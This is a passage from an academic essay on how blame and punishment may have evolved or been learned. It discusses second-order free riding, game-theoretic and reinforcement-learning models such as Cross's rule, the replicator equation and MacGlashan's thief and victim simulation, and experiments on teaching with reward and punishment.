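| 1 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | 25 | 36 | 33 |
| 10 | 50 | 76 | 78 |

If Lok cannot overcome his fear, Ha loses 4 by shouting, however many trips remain. The value of shouting therefore depends on how much Lok would improve, while the value of leaving depends on how he compares with other possible partners. The training-signal account explains blame by partner control, but if blame evolved mainly for partner choice, its effect on Lok's later conduct could be a by-product.

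### Who pays to punish

Ha and Lok are alone, but in a larger group somebody else could do the shouting. Suppose one member of a hunting party is a free rider, who takes a full share of the meat but leaves the hunting to the others. If anyone punishes him, he will start to hunt, and every other member will get 2 more units of meat from each hunt. Whoever punishes him loses the equivalent of 5 units, because he may hit back. After one hunt, the punisher is 3 units worse off (2 − 5), and each member who didn't punish him is 2 better off. After four hunts, the punisher is 3 better off (8 − 5), but those other members are each 8 better off.

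The *second-order free-rider problem* is that everyone benefits when someone else takes on the burden of punishing free riders. Members who cooperate but never punish do better than members who do both, so they replace the punishers over generations. Free riding then becomes advantageous again.

Punishment is more likely to evolve if the benefits last for four hunts, because punishing is then worthwhile for someone who expects nobody else to do it. Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, note that punishment can increase at first in such cases but cannot exceed a modest frequency. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the 1992 models ends with a mix of cooperators who punish, cooperators who do not, and free riders, many of whom now work because someone punished them.

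Those free riders have changed their behavior, but in many later models, according to Krasnow and colleagues, free riders never respond to punishment. Punishment only lowers their fitness (roughly, how many offspring they leave), so free riding becomes rarer in the next generation. Such a model can show how a disposition to punish might spread, but it doesn't support the training-signal account, because nobody in it learns anything.

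Krasnow and colleagues simulated agents who respond to punishment. Each agent punishes free riders with some probability, which can evolve. An agent who has been punished remembers the punisher and cooperates whenever that punisher is present. The simulations ran for 10,000 generations with groups of 5 to 25, some with fixed members and some with changing members. Punishment and cooperation evolved easily, without any selection between groups. The result depends on punishment harming a free rider more than cooperating would.

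In these simulations, a punisher benefits by meeting the reformed free rider again. But people also punish in encounters they know will happen only once. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, call this an evolutionary puzzle, because existing models made altruistic cooperation among nonrelatives stable only in small groups. Part of the answer may be that the burden of punishing shrinks as punishment makes free riders rare and leaves hardly anyone to punish, while the burden of cooperating stays the same.

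### Cooperation "or anything else"

In the model from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups", people punish rule breakers and also punish anyone who fails to punish rule breakers. This kind of punishment can allow cooperation to evolve, but it can do the same for any other behavior the rules require.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose everyone in a group of ten does this. Obeying the rule costs a member k, punishing an offender costs c, and the other nine together take P from anyone they punish. Breaking the rule saves k and costs P. Letting an offender off saves c and also costs P. So each member does best to obey and to punish as long as

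P > k and P > c.

Neither condition includes the rule's benefit to the group. If each of the nine takes 2 from an offender, P is 18, which is more than enough to make people wear a hat that costs them 1 or burn food worth 5, even though they would all be better off without the food-burning rule.

So even if blame exists to train people, that does not determine what it trains them to do. A group may blame an act even if discouraging it never helped anyone. The result also challenges the premise that judges gain from the change in conduct. A member of this group who punishes a bareheaded neighbor benefits by avoiding punishment himself, not from the neighbor wearing a hat.

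The training-signal account does not by itself explain why groups so often blame theft and so seldom blame generosity. Boyd, Richerson and others have proposed that cooperative rules spread through competition between groups, because groups that have them do better. Krasnow and colleagues think group competition is unnecessary if punishers benefit directly from the work they get out of free riders. But their simulations do not allow agents to punish cooperators, which excludes many harmful rules. Krasnow and colleagues also doubt that real people punish those who fail to punish.

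### Anger, permission and intention

Matteo Mameli's "Meat Made Us Moral" (2013) traces moral judgment to the hunting of large game, which gave free riders something worth taking. As Fischborn (2023) describes the theory in *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility*, to judge that an act is morally required is to have four dispositions: anger at those who fail to do it, guilt at failing to do it oneself, anger at those who lack this anger and guilt, and guilt at lacking them oneself.

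*Meta-anger*, or anger at people who are not angry at a wrongdoer, is supposed to explain why blame seems deserved. On this account, thinking that someone deserves a scolding means being ready to get angry with anyone who would let him off. Meta-anger also addresses the second-order free-rider problem, because a bystander who leaves the punishing to others has to face their anger.

The ethnographic record does not support Mameli's account. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed punishment in fifty hunter-gatherer groups, chosen because they seemed to live much as people did 45,000 years ago. He found no mention of anyone punishing a non-punisher, although people often stood aside, especially the offender's relatives. Mameli replies that these groups expect everyone at least to disapprove but, as Fischborn points out, gives no evidence for this. Gibson adds that meta-anger protects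 punishers only once it is common, so it is unclear how it could have spread from a few people. And as Fischborn says, a judgment that someone deserves blame is primarily about that person and only secondarily about how bystanders should react.

Fischborn's own account starts with two hunters who have made a kill and a third man who tries to take the meat. The hunters need to detect the violation and feel that it demands a response. Fischborn thinks that in the earliest form of blame, perhaps 400,000 years ago, the thief's intentions did not excuse him. But the thief may fight, and each hunter would rather let the other confront him, so they also need to sense whether both are willing to act. Fischborn thinks this check on social permission began in the hunting pair and later worked through gossip in larger groups.

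He takes an example from the Mbuti of central Africa. A man named Cephu quietly moved his net so that the animals the others were driving would run into it first. The others walked back to camp in a bad mood, until one of them called Cephu an animal. Then they all listed his faults, including his dirty camp. They shamed him, threatened to expel him and made him give up the meat.

A 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles suggests that cooperation can evolve when group members punish cheaters collectively, as Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* reports. The model complements the training-signal account because checking for others' support first makes judging less risky. It also predicts that people who expect no support will hold back from blaming even someone who would certainly reform.

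Fischborn's account may also explain why people blame more readily than they praise. Fischborn suggests that overlooking a bully or a thief was more dangerous than overlooking a kindness, which made people quicker to scrutinize bad acts. A difference in how well reward and punishment train people does not seem to be the reason, because a review of experiments found that the two raised cooperation by statistically indistinguishable amounts.

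He leaves open how intentions came to matter, but Gibson argues that they mattered from the start. Gibson reasons that if our ancestors already had an ability that would have been useful for blaming, they probably used it that way. Chimpanzees get much less upset with an experimenter who offers a grape and accidentally drops it than with one who offers it and pulls it away. In another study, chimpanzees copied a person's deliberate actions and ignored accidental ones. The common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, which lived about six million years ago, could therefore probably tell deliberate acts from accidents too.

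Gibson thinks this ability was useful above all for partner choice. Suppose Lok throws a spear at an animal and accidentally hits another hunter, Mal. If Ha cannot tell an accident from an attack, he will avoid a good partner. Or suppose Mal brings home a carcass to keep for himself but cannot defend it, and everyone takes some. If Ha considers only the outcome, he will mistake Mal for a generous man. In the honey case, the loss is the same whether Lok panicked or spitefully let the hive fall, but spite would give Ha a much better reason to look for another partner.

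People's judgments today partly fit this. In Cushman's studies, people judged someone's character mainly by his intentions, but the punishment they thought he deserved depended more on the harm he caused. In experiments by J. Kiley Hamlin, infants in their first year preferred a puppet that had harmed another by accident to one that had tried and failed to harm another. Yet adults in some societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia and Angola, seem to give intentions little or no weight. Gibson suggests that infants in those societies start out like infants elsewhere and that their culture changes how they judge. Studies of those infants could test this.

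The evidence that character judgment serves partner choice is stronger than the evidence that intention played a role in the earliest blame. Gibson concedes that an inference from "available and useful" to "used" may be very weak. Intentions also matter for partner control, since scolding is more likely to change what a wrongdoer chooses to do than what happens to him. Partner control and partner choice differ when the wrongdoer cannot change, because training him is then pointless but others still have good reason to remember what he did and avoid him.

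### Fairness, sides and reputation

In "A Mutualistic Approach to Morality" (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber derive the sense of fairness from partner choice. For example, if two people, Lok and Ha, could each get 5 of every 10 units of honey by working with someone else, Lok will leave Ha over an offer of 3, and Ha has no reason to offer 7. Where people can choose their partners, those who care about fair shares attract good ones, so selection can favor caring about fairness for its own sake.

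One theory is that punishment restores fairness between the wrongdoer and the victim, so the penalty people want should depend on how unequal the act has left them. If punishment is instead meant to train the wrongdoer, the right penalty depends on what he stood to gain and how often he gets caught. Mentawai and American participants wanted harsher penalties when the victim had suffered more, even though the aggressor had gained no more, which fits the fairness theory better.

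In "A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality" (2013), Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that bystanders to a quarrel do best to all take the same side, because evenly matched fights are long and damaging. They could all back the stronger party, but that lets bullies do as they please. If they each back their friends, they may split into evenly matched sides. Siding against whoever broke a known rule avoids both problems.

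This theory predicts that people will care about which rule someone broke even when no harm came of it, and will condemn their own friends under the same rule. Boyd and Richerson's result weakens the contrast with the training account, since training can also keep a harmless act forbidden. A better test is whether people lose interest in punishing once everyone has taken the same side. Bystanders who only want to coordinate would then have no reason to penalize the wrongdoer, even one who has learned nothing.

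Jillian Jordan and colleagues propose in "Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness" (2016) that people who punish a thief on someone else's behalf are showing onlookers that they can be trusted. Onlookers can take the punishment as evidence because punishing may be less of a burden, on balance, for people who have good reasons to behave well anyway. Gibson similarly thinks that punishing a food thief benefits the punisher mainly by showing that they are a good partner, and only secondarily by reforming the thief.

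If people punish to advertise their trustworthiness, they should punish more in front of an audience. The training hypothesis predicts the same, because onlookers can also learn from the thief's example. A more informative test is to give people another way to show they are trustworthy, such as helping someone. If punishment is an advertisement, they should then punish less, although the thief and the onlookers have just as much to learn.

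### Payback without a lesson

Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, argues that anger and vengefulness are much older than any of this, and that their original function did not depend on anyone learning. He gives the example of male rats, which attack strange males that enter their territory. The intruder usually turns defensive, and rats that have lost one fight are more likely to give way in the next, so the intruder already poses little threat. Yet if the intruder cannot escape, the resident may keep attacking for almost an hour. Wiegman thinks that if the attacks were for deterrence, they ought to stop when the intruder gives in.

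He explains them with a model called the *war of attrition*. Two animals compete for a resource worth v. Both lose more the longer they fight, and the one that holds out longer gets the resource. In the stable strategy, each animal chooses at random how long to persist, and on average is willing to continue until its losses from the fight equal v. The expected gain is then zero. The animals would do better to toss a coin, which would give each of them v/2 on average without a fight.

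Ownership can replace the coin if whoever arrived first keeps the resource. But if owners gave way whenever they were attacked, an intruder that ignored the convention would gain nearly v every time. If owners instead fight back for a random length of time, as before, the intruder's expected gain is zero, which is no better than walking away. Wiegman proposes that payback motives evolved to make owners fight this way, even when the immediate loss exceeds the benefit.

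The theory predicts payback in animals that cannot distinguish accidental from intentional harm, and attacks that continue after the target has submitted. It also predicts anger at frustrated expectations when nobody has shown any disregard, and there is some evidence of this in human infants. The welfare trade-off theory of Petersen and colleagues, which treats anger as a way of making others take one's interests more seriously, does not predict such anger.

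However, the evidence from rats is weaker than it seems. The resident's attacks would normally drive the intruder out, but the intruder can't leave a closed cage, so the resident still faces an intruder in its territory. Wiegman also accepts that selection could later have adapted payback motives for deterrence. A motive that first evolved for holding territory could therefore owe much of its present form in people to its effect on what others learn.

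### Blame that children learn

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, doubts that people inherit any mechanism specialized for norms. She thinks they inherit general learning abilities, which many animals share, and a stronger interest in other people. Children build the rest from what they see and hear, especially from adults who comment on what is and isn't allowed.

The earliest enforcement of norms can be very simple. Familiar things are pleasant and surprises tend to be unpleasant, so a child who sees someone behave oddly feels bad and becomes less friendly. This discourages odd behavior, even though the child is not trying to change anyone. Children can also learn by trial and error that saying "No!" or "Stop!" makes others stop.

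Heyes applies this to experiments in which a child watches an adult move an object and then sees a puppet move it differently. Three-year-olds often protest, and so do some eighteen-month-olds. Other psychologists take the protest as a sign that the child has grasped a rule. Heyes suggests testing her account by familiarizing the child with the puppet's way of moving the object beforehand, or by rewarding the child for doing the opposite of what the adult does. If she is right, familiarity should reduce the protests, and children rewarded for doing the opposite should protest when the puppet copies the adult.

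Her view also weakens Gibson's argument from infant behavior. She cites modeling work in which general associative learning could produce infants' preference for helpful characters over unhelpful ones. If so, a preference can appear in the first year without having evolved for judging others.

The training-signal account allows individuals to learn the disposition to judge, so it is compatible with a child saying "Stop!" because it works. Disapproval of behavior just because it is unfamiliar is harder for the account to explain, since it should occur whether or not anyone gains by discouraging the behavior. A study that Heyes describes suggests that such disapproval does occur. Children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained that it wasn't allowed.

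## Mathematical models comparing evolution with learning

A father may scold because scolding has worked for him before, or because quick-tempered ancestors left more descendants. In "Selection by Consequences" (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that reinforcement keeps the acts that bring good results, much as natural selection keeps the variants that leave more offspring. Neither process requires anyone to foresee the result. Skinner also thought that natural selection had produced the capacity to learn by reinforcement.

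### From a learning rule to the equation for selection

For one simple learning rule, which the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, the likeness is close to exact. Cross's learner keeps no estimates of value. It has only a probability for each option, and its payoffs run from 0 to 1. After choosing option i and receiving u_i, it revises the probabilities like this:

p_i ← p_i + u_i(1 − p_i)

p_j ← p_j − u_i p_j, for every other option j

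A payoff of 1 makes the learner certain to choose i next time, a payoff of 0 changes nothing, and a payoff in between moves p_i that fraction of the way to 1. The probabilities of the other options fall so that the total stays at 1.

On average, p_i changes by the following amount. It rises only when the learner chooses i, which happens with probability p_i. It falls when the learner chooses some other option j, which happens with probability p_j. So

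E(Δp_i) = p_i · u_i(1 − p_i) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j · u_j p_i

Every term contains p_i, and taking it out gives

E(Δp_i) = p_i (u_i − p_i u_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_j u_j) = p_i (u_i − Σ_j p_j u_j)

The sum at the end is the learner's average payoff, so an option tends to become more likely if it pays better than average.

Biologists use an equation of the same form, the *replicator equation*, for a population made up of several inherited types:

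dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − Σ_j x_j f_j)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, and f_i is its fitness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning, and interprets the same number as either a population share or an action probability.

Suppose a girl is equally likely to hoard her toys or share them, and that hoarding has a payoff of 0.8 and sharing has a payoff of 0.4. The average payoff is 0.6, so the expected change in her probability of hoarding is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. Calculating each outcome separately gives the same answer. If she hoards, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If she shares, it falls to 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, which is 0.1 higher than the initial probability.

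If her father's scolding reduces the payoff of hoarding to 0.2, the expected change becomes 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.05, and she drifts toward sharing. When she hoards and he scolds her, her probability of hoarding still rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because under Cross's rule any payoff above zero strengthens the act. The scolding works only because sharing now has the higher payoff and so is strengthened more.

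A single choice moves the girl from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.3, and only the average of the two is 0.6. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) took a continuous-time limit and proved that the learner's path then converges to that of the replicator equation. In practice this means multiplying each revision by a small learning rate α and letting the learner make correspondingly more choices. With α = 0.01, one choice moves the girl only to 0.504 or 0.498, and she needs about a hundred choices to move by 0.1, by which time most of the luck has averaged out. Later researchers extended the link to learners that do estimate values, as *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) recounts, though for these learners the amount of random exploration can change which outcomes are stable.

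The result means that evolutionary models in which free riders never learn and punishment only reduces their offspring can also be read as models of learning. If x is one person's probability of free riding and f is the reward they get from it, the same equation describes how that person learns from punishment. But this works only if whatever lowers fitness in the original model also feels bad to the person, to a similar degree.

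### Where the likeness ends

Selection and learning can have the same limit as their steps shrink and still behave differently when the steps are large. If hoarders and sharers were inherited types with separate generations, and left offspring in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, the hoarders' share would rise from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or about 0.67. The learner's probability of hoarding goes to 0.6 on average. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos) compares a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm. All three have the replicator equation as their limit, but in discrete time they can behave drastically differently, even in very simple games with two options.

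Luck also affects a single learner more than a large population. As *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes, a Cross learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. With α = 1, each act of sharing multiplies the girl's probability of hoarding by 0.6. If she begins at 0.5, she has roughly a 22 percent chance of sharing every time, although hoarding pays twice as much. An inferior gene can also take over a small population by luck, but in a large population where both types are common, a gene with a twofold advantage nearly always wins.

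The replicator equation also does not always converge. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it, so Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, looked for learning rules based on other equations.

One could try to save the likeness by writing both processes more generally. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and most common learning algorithms as

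Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ is whatever changes (the average trait of a population, or the parameters of one network), f is a push toward better performance, M rescales that push, b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. The equation is very general because it starts from a definition of change and rearranges it. Frank says plainly that it is not an empirical hypothesis. So it cannot help anyone find out whether people blame because of their genes or because of what they learned as children.

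The differences between selection and learning matter more here than their shared form. Selection needs variation among individuals, but a learner can supply its own by trying different acts at different times. Genes retained by selection outlast the animals that carry them, while what an individual learns is lost when it dies unless others have copied it. Learning can also be much faster. A father can find out in an afternoon whether scolding stops a quarrel, whereas selection for scolding fathers would take many generations.

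The remaining difference, and the most important one for blame, is that a learner needs a reward function. Selection needs only that some variants leave more descendants than others, and nothing has to feel good or bad. If the girl did not mind her father's angry voice, his scolding would not change u, however much his anger might harm her later in life. Learning can explain how an unpleasant voice changes her choices, but not why she finds it unpleasant.

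### Evolved rewards and learned values

Selection could determine what a learner finds rewarding, while the learner finds out what brings those rewards. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built a simulated world that worked this way. Each creature inherited an evaluation network, which scored how good its situation was and stayed the same for life, and an action network, which learned during life to choose acts that improved the score. Selection, rather than a programmer, shaped what the creatures valued, because a creature whose inherited scores led it to learn useless habits tended to die before it could reproduce. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced more successful populations than either did alone.

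Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward function natural selection should favor. Their simulations show that what they call the fitness-based reward function, which rewards only what counts toward fitness, such as eating, can be a poor one.

In one simulation, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the agent has one time step in which to eat before the prey escapes, and it must then wait for the box to close again or walk to the other one. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime. The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which extends the update rule from the toy example by adding what is likely to come next:

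Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ (0.99 here) makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones.

Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions and measured how much the agents ate under each. The best one rewarded both eating and opening a box, although opening a box does not itself feed the agent. Agents with that reward function learned to run back and forth and eat from both boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. In another version, no food appeared until halfway through life. Agents rewarded for opening boxes spent the first half doing so, and had already learned to open them when the food came. The reward for opening boxes had to be the right size, because under some reward functions the agents kept both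 boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

The gap was much larger in the other simulation. A worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared elsewhere. The agent could see the worm only when standing on it, and planned its moves using a model of the world that did not include where it had already looked.

| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps (average) |
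|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: mostly for doing what it had not done recently, a little for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for worms got stuck and nearly starved, while the agent rewarded mostly for novelty ate very well. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards should capture what is useful across many environments, and that agents should learn what is particular to their own. For example, boxes have to be opened wherever they are, so an inherited reward for opening them is useful, but each agent has to learn where its own boxes are.

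Punishing a cheat, like opening a box, brings nothing by itself but may lead to something useful. Selection could therefore make punishing feel good, even if the punisher has no idea what it leads to. The simulations suggest that this is possible in principle, but they do not model natural selection in detail, because the researchers simply searched a list of reward functions for the best one. *Mimicking Evolution With Reinforcement Learning* points out that as agents evolve, they change their environment and with it what counts as fitness, so rewards that suited their ancestors can suit them less.

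### The thief and the victim

MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, applied this arrangement to punishment. In their simulation, Q-learning agents could steal from one another and punish thieves. The agents reproduced in proportion to their objective payoffs, but learned from an inherited subjective reward function that could evolve. Punishing could therefore be subjectively rewarding even though it always lowered the agent's objective payoff in the short run. Morris and colleagues later studied the game in more depth, using an evolutionary analysis, simulations and an experiment.

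Suppose that in this game each theft moves 2 units from the victim to the thief, and the victim can then give up 1 more unit to make the thief lose 4. A thief gains 2 units if he goes unpunished and has a net loss of 2 if he is punished. Once a theft has happened, the victim always does better at that moment by not punishing it.

Suppose both of them learn by the simple rule from the toy example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no thought for the future. The thief starts by valuing stealing at 2 and leaving the victim alone at 0. The victim has a slight inclination to punish, valued at 0.5 against 0 for letting the theft go. The thief steals and the victim punishes. Then

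value of stealing: 2 + 0.5(−2 − 2) = 0

value of punishing: 0.5 + 0.5(−1 − 0.5) = −0.25

The victim has now learned, correctly, that punishing hurts him, so he no longer does it. The thief is undecided, so sooner or later he steals again, goes unpunished, and his value for stealing rises to 1. From then on he steals every time. If the victim had punished him once more, the thief's value for stealing would have fallen to −1 and he would have stopped.

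An inherited taste for revenge would fix this. If punishing brings the victim a pleasure worth 3, it feels like −1 + 3 = 2. Each act of punishment then makes the next more attractive, so the victim cannot learn from experience to stop. The table gives the objective payoffs, without the pleasure, over twenty encounters between the same two players, if a thief who learns stops stealing after two punishments and a victim who learns stops punishing after one.

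| | Victim always punishes | Victim learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thief always steals | thief −40, victim −60 | thief +36, victim −41 |
| Thief learns | thief −4, victim −6 | thief +36, victim −41 |

If everyone in a population learns, a mutant victim who always punishes gets −6 instead of −41, so this strategy spreads. A mutant thief who always steals gains nothing at first, and once most victims always punish, he gets −40 while a thief who learns gets −4. The population ends up with victims who always punish and thieves who learn whether to steal.

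The opposite arrangement can also hold. If thieves never stop stealing, even when punished, a victim is better off learning to give up (−41) than punishing forever (−60), and the thieves have no reason to change. In the analysis of Morris and colleagues, which arrangement evolves depends on who would back down first if both sides could learn, because that side has more to gain from being unable to learn. If the thief in the example gave up after one punishment and the victim only after two, a thief who learned would get −2 and a thief who never gave up would get 2 × (−2) + 18 × 2 = 32, so selection would favor thieves who never give up.

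Victims seem more likely than thieves to back down, because punishing harms the victim immediately, while the benefit, fewer thefts, comes later. A thief experiences both the gain and the penalty within a single encounter.

Flexibility does not benefit the thief in every population either. A thief with an unshakable instinct never to steal gets 0, which is better than the learner's −4 if every victim punishes. Learning pays only if there are some victims who don't. If a fraction m of victims never punish, the learner gets 40 from each of those and −4 from each of the others, so he beats the honest thief when

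40m > 4(1 − m), that is, m > 1/11.

This matches what MacGlashan and colleagues found. Their agents typically evolved a bias against theft that was weak enough for experience to overcome quickly, so they could still exploit victims who did not punish. The bias toward punishing thieves was typically too strong to unlearn.

They also ran a behavioral experiment and found qualitatively the same pattern in people, who were flexible about stealing but persisted in punishing theft. This is what one would expect if human anger evolved as it did in the simulation. But the participants had grown up among people who praise standing up for oneself, so they may have learned to punish theft over many years before the experiment. Someone who learned slowly about punishing would also look rigid in a short game. The experiment supports the claim that people are harder to train as victims than as thieves,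 but gives much weaker support to any claim about where that difference came from.

The model gives the training-signal account a worked example of punishment that trains people although the punisher isn't trying to train anyone, which the philosophical arguments lacked. The victim with a taste for revenge punishes because it feels good, and does not represent the thief's future conduct at all. But the thief's values change, the victim benefits from the change, and selection favors the taste for revenge for that reason. We would therefore expect punishers to have retributive motives. The victim in fact does better by ignoring results, because a victim who checked after each theft whether punishing had benefited him would conclude that it hadn't and stop.

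### What the result depends on

As with the scolding father, the penalty has to exceed the thief's gain, and the two players have to meet often enough for the prevented thefts to outweigh what the victim loses by punishing. If they met only twice, the always-punishing victim would lose 6 and the learning victim 5. The thief also has to be a learner, and the victim has to be shortsighted. A victim who could predict how the thief's values would change might not need a taste for revenge, and could deliberately punish twice and stop when punishing became useless.

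The thief must also know whom he is dealing with. In the table, the same two people meet repeatedly, so he learns this from experience. With strangers, he would need to learn a victim's reputation, which takes effort. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models this case. A passerby can take an owner's resource, worth v, and the owner can yield or fight. A fight leaves each of them worse off by c, and checking the owner's reputation first leaves the passerby worse off by a.

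Deterrence then undermines itself. If every owner would fight, nobody needs to check reputations, and everybody leaves property alone. But owners who never have to fight can lose the disposition to do so without penalty, and once enough of them have lost it, taking property becomes advantageous again. Berger and De Silva show that the only evolutionarily stable state is one where everyone takes and everyone yields.

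They also find that deterrence can often start and persist if passersby learn only what an owner did last time. Passersby who check reputations make it worthwhile for owners to fight. Later, passersby stop checking, but by then most owners are ready to fight and passersby leave them alone. People in this model switch to whatever works best at the moment, so behavior changes faster than it would under selection or Cross's rule.

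More information makes things worse. A passerby gains on average (1 − Q)v − Qc by taking from an owner who fights with probability Q, which is zero when

Q = v / (v + c).

With v = c = 1, an owner who fights half the time is just barely not worth robbing. If passersby can observe that probability accurately, owners have no reason to fight more often, so they all come to fight about equally often. Passersby then learn nothing by checking, so they stop, and deterrence collapses. An owner known only by his last fight cannot limit his fighting in this way. This result fits a hot temper better than a calculated one, although the model contains no emotions.

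The thief in the table also never retaliates. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* presents a model of group cooperation in which retaliation can evolve. With occasional mutations, punishment could still raise the level of cooperation, but it could not keep a population fully cooperative. If a real thief responded to punishment with another theft or a blow, a rigid punisher could lose far more than 1 unit each time.

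Even when people do judge rigidly, the reason may be unrelated to stubborn victims and teachable thieves. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* compares a flexible norm, which keeps trusting people who appear to have failed to contribute because of hardship, with a rigid norm that withholds trust from them. In that model, only the flexible norm can sustain cooperation when people are patient and hardship is hard to fake. As people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, the flexible norm fails and only the rigid one sustains cooperation. A group might refuse excuses because it cannot tell which are true, even if refusing them never taught anyone to contribute more.

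## Experiments on how people teach with reward and punishment

Ho and colleagues use an example in *Social is special* to show what ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out. A mentor praises his student Allen for writing short, clear sentences, which Allen does not like at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing short sentences because he has come to like them. If he wrote them only for praise, he would stop soon after the praise did, just as the girl in the toy example goes back to hoarding.

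### Reward to collect, or information about value

On their account, a learner can treat praise as something to get more of, like honey (*reward feedback*), or as her teacher's comment on the value of what she did (*value feedback*). In response, she can change her estimates of value (*value update*) or her reward function itself (*reward update*), in which case she comes to find rewarding what her teacher finds rewarding. Ordinary reinforcement learning combines reward feedback with value update.

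The girl values having the toys to herself at 3 and a shared game at 1. Her father praises her for sharing and then leaves.

| How she takes his praise | What the praise changes | What happens after he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward to collect | Sharing now brings praise, so its value rises | Its value falls back toward 1 |
| As information about value | She raises her estimate to what he seems to think sharing is worth | Her estimate stays up until her own experience contradicts it |
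| As a reason to adopt his reward function | Sharing becomes rewarding in itself | Each shared game confirms the lesson |

Suppose she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worth 4 in the long run, perhaps because it leads to friendships, and sets her estimate to 4. Her father's later silence does not lower it, because she does not treat silence as feedback. But a shared game still gives her only 1 at the time, so her own experience could lower the estimate as quickly as if she had treated the praise itself as a reward. Her estimate stays high only if she believes that most of the reward will come later, so that one dull afternoon is not evidence against it. Ho and colleagues accept that her estimate will eventually fade if she never finds the benefit.

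The effects of a reward update last longer. If she comes to enjoy sharing so much that a shared game is worth 4 to her, two games raise the value she places on sharing from 1 to 2.5 and then to 3.25, even with nobody there to praise her. Further games bring it closer to 4. The same learning process that erased the praised child's lesson now maintains it, and she may start looking for new occasions to share.

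It is less obvious why natural selection would let a learner change her own rewards, since she might come to enjoy things that harm her. Ho and colleagues answer that other people's tastes can be a good guide. If a child notices that the healthiest adults around her enjoy avocados, she might do well to enjoy them too. People may also trust her more if she likes sharing than if she shares to get something. As with Sripada's Detroit Lions fan, biology may fix whose tastes she is disposed to adopt, but she could still end up with very different rewards depending on her family.

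Value feedback also lets a learner infer more from each scolding. For example, a toddler climbs onto a chair from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that his mother knows is a butcher's knife. She scolds him for it. If he takes this as a comment on value, he can infer that the counter and the shiny object are probably bad too, because the chair was valuable to him only as a way to reach them. He has no such reason to avoid the refrigerator, although it is just as close to the chair.

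### Two models of a learner

The framework describes how learners could use feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked which kind of learner people's teaching suits. They compared two models. In both, a learner in situation s takes action a, and the teacher responds with feedback f, a number from −1 (a strong punishment) to 1 (a strong reward).

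The *reward-maximizing learner* treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It estimates

Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π E_π[γf_{t+1} + γ²f_{t+2} + … | s_t, a_t]

and in each situation takes the action with the highest Q. The formula adds the feedback it gets now to the most feedback it could expect afterwards under any policy π, with γ as the discount rate, as in Q-learning.

The *action-signaling learner* treats feedback as information about which action is correct. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which one:

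P(π* | h_t) ∝ P(π*) · ∏_i P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*)

Here h_t is everything that has happened so far, P(π*) is how probable the learner thought each policy was at the start, and the product runs over all the feedback it has received. It then takes the action that is most probably the right one:

π_AS(s) = argmax_a Σ_π* P(a | π*, s) · P(π* | h_t)

P(a | π*, s) is 1 if policy π* chooses a in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

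The learner also has to assume something about how teachers give feedback. In the experiments with this learner, the assumed probability of feedback f was 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) for a correct action and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) for an incorrect one. Their ratio, e^(2f), is the factor by which feedback multiplies the odds that the action was correct. A biscuit (f = 1) multiplies the odds by about 7.4, spoken praise (f = 0.5) by 2.7, and silence (f = 0) by 1. A dog that starts out thinking two possible moves are equally likely to be correct is 88 percent sure of one move after getting one biscuit for it, and 98 percent sure after two. If its owner then stops giving biscuits, it stays 98 percent sure.

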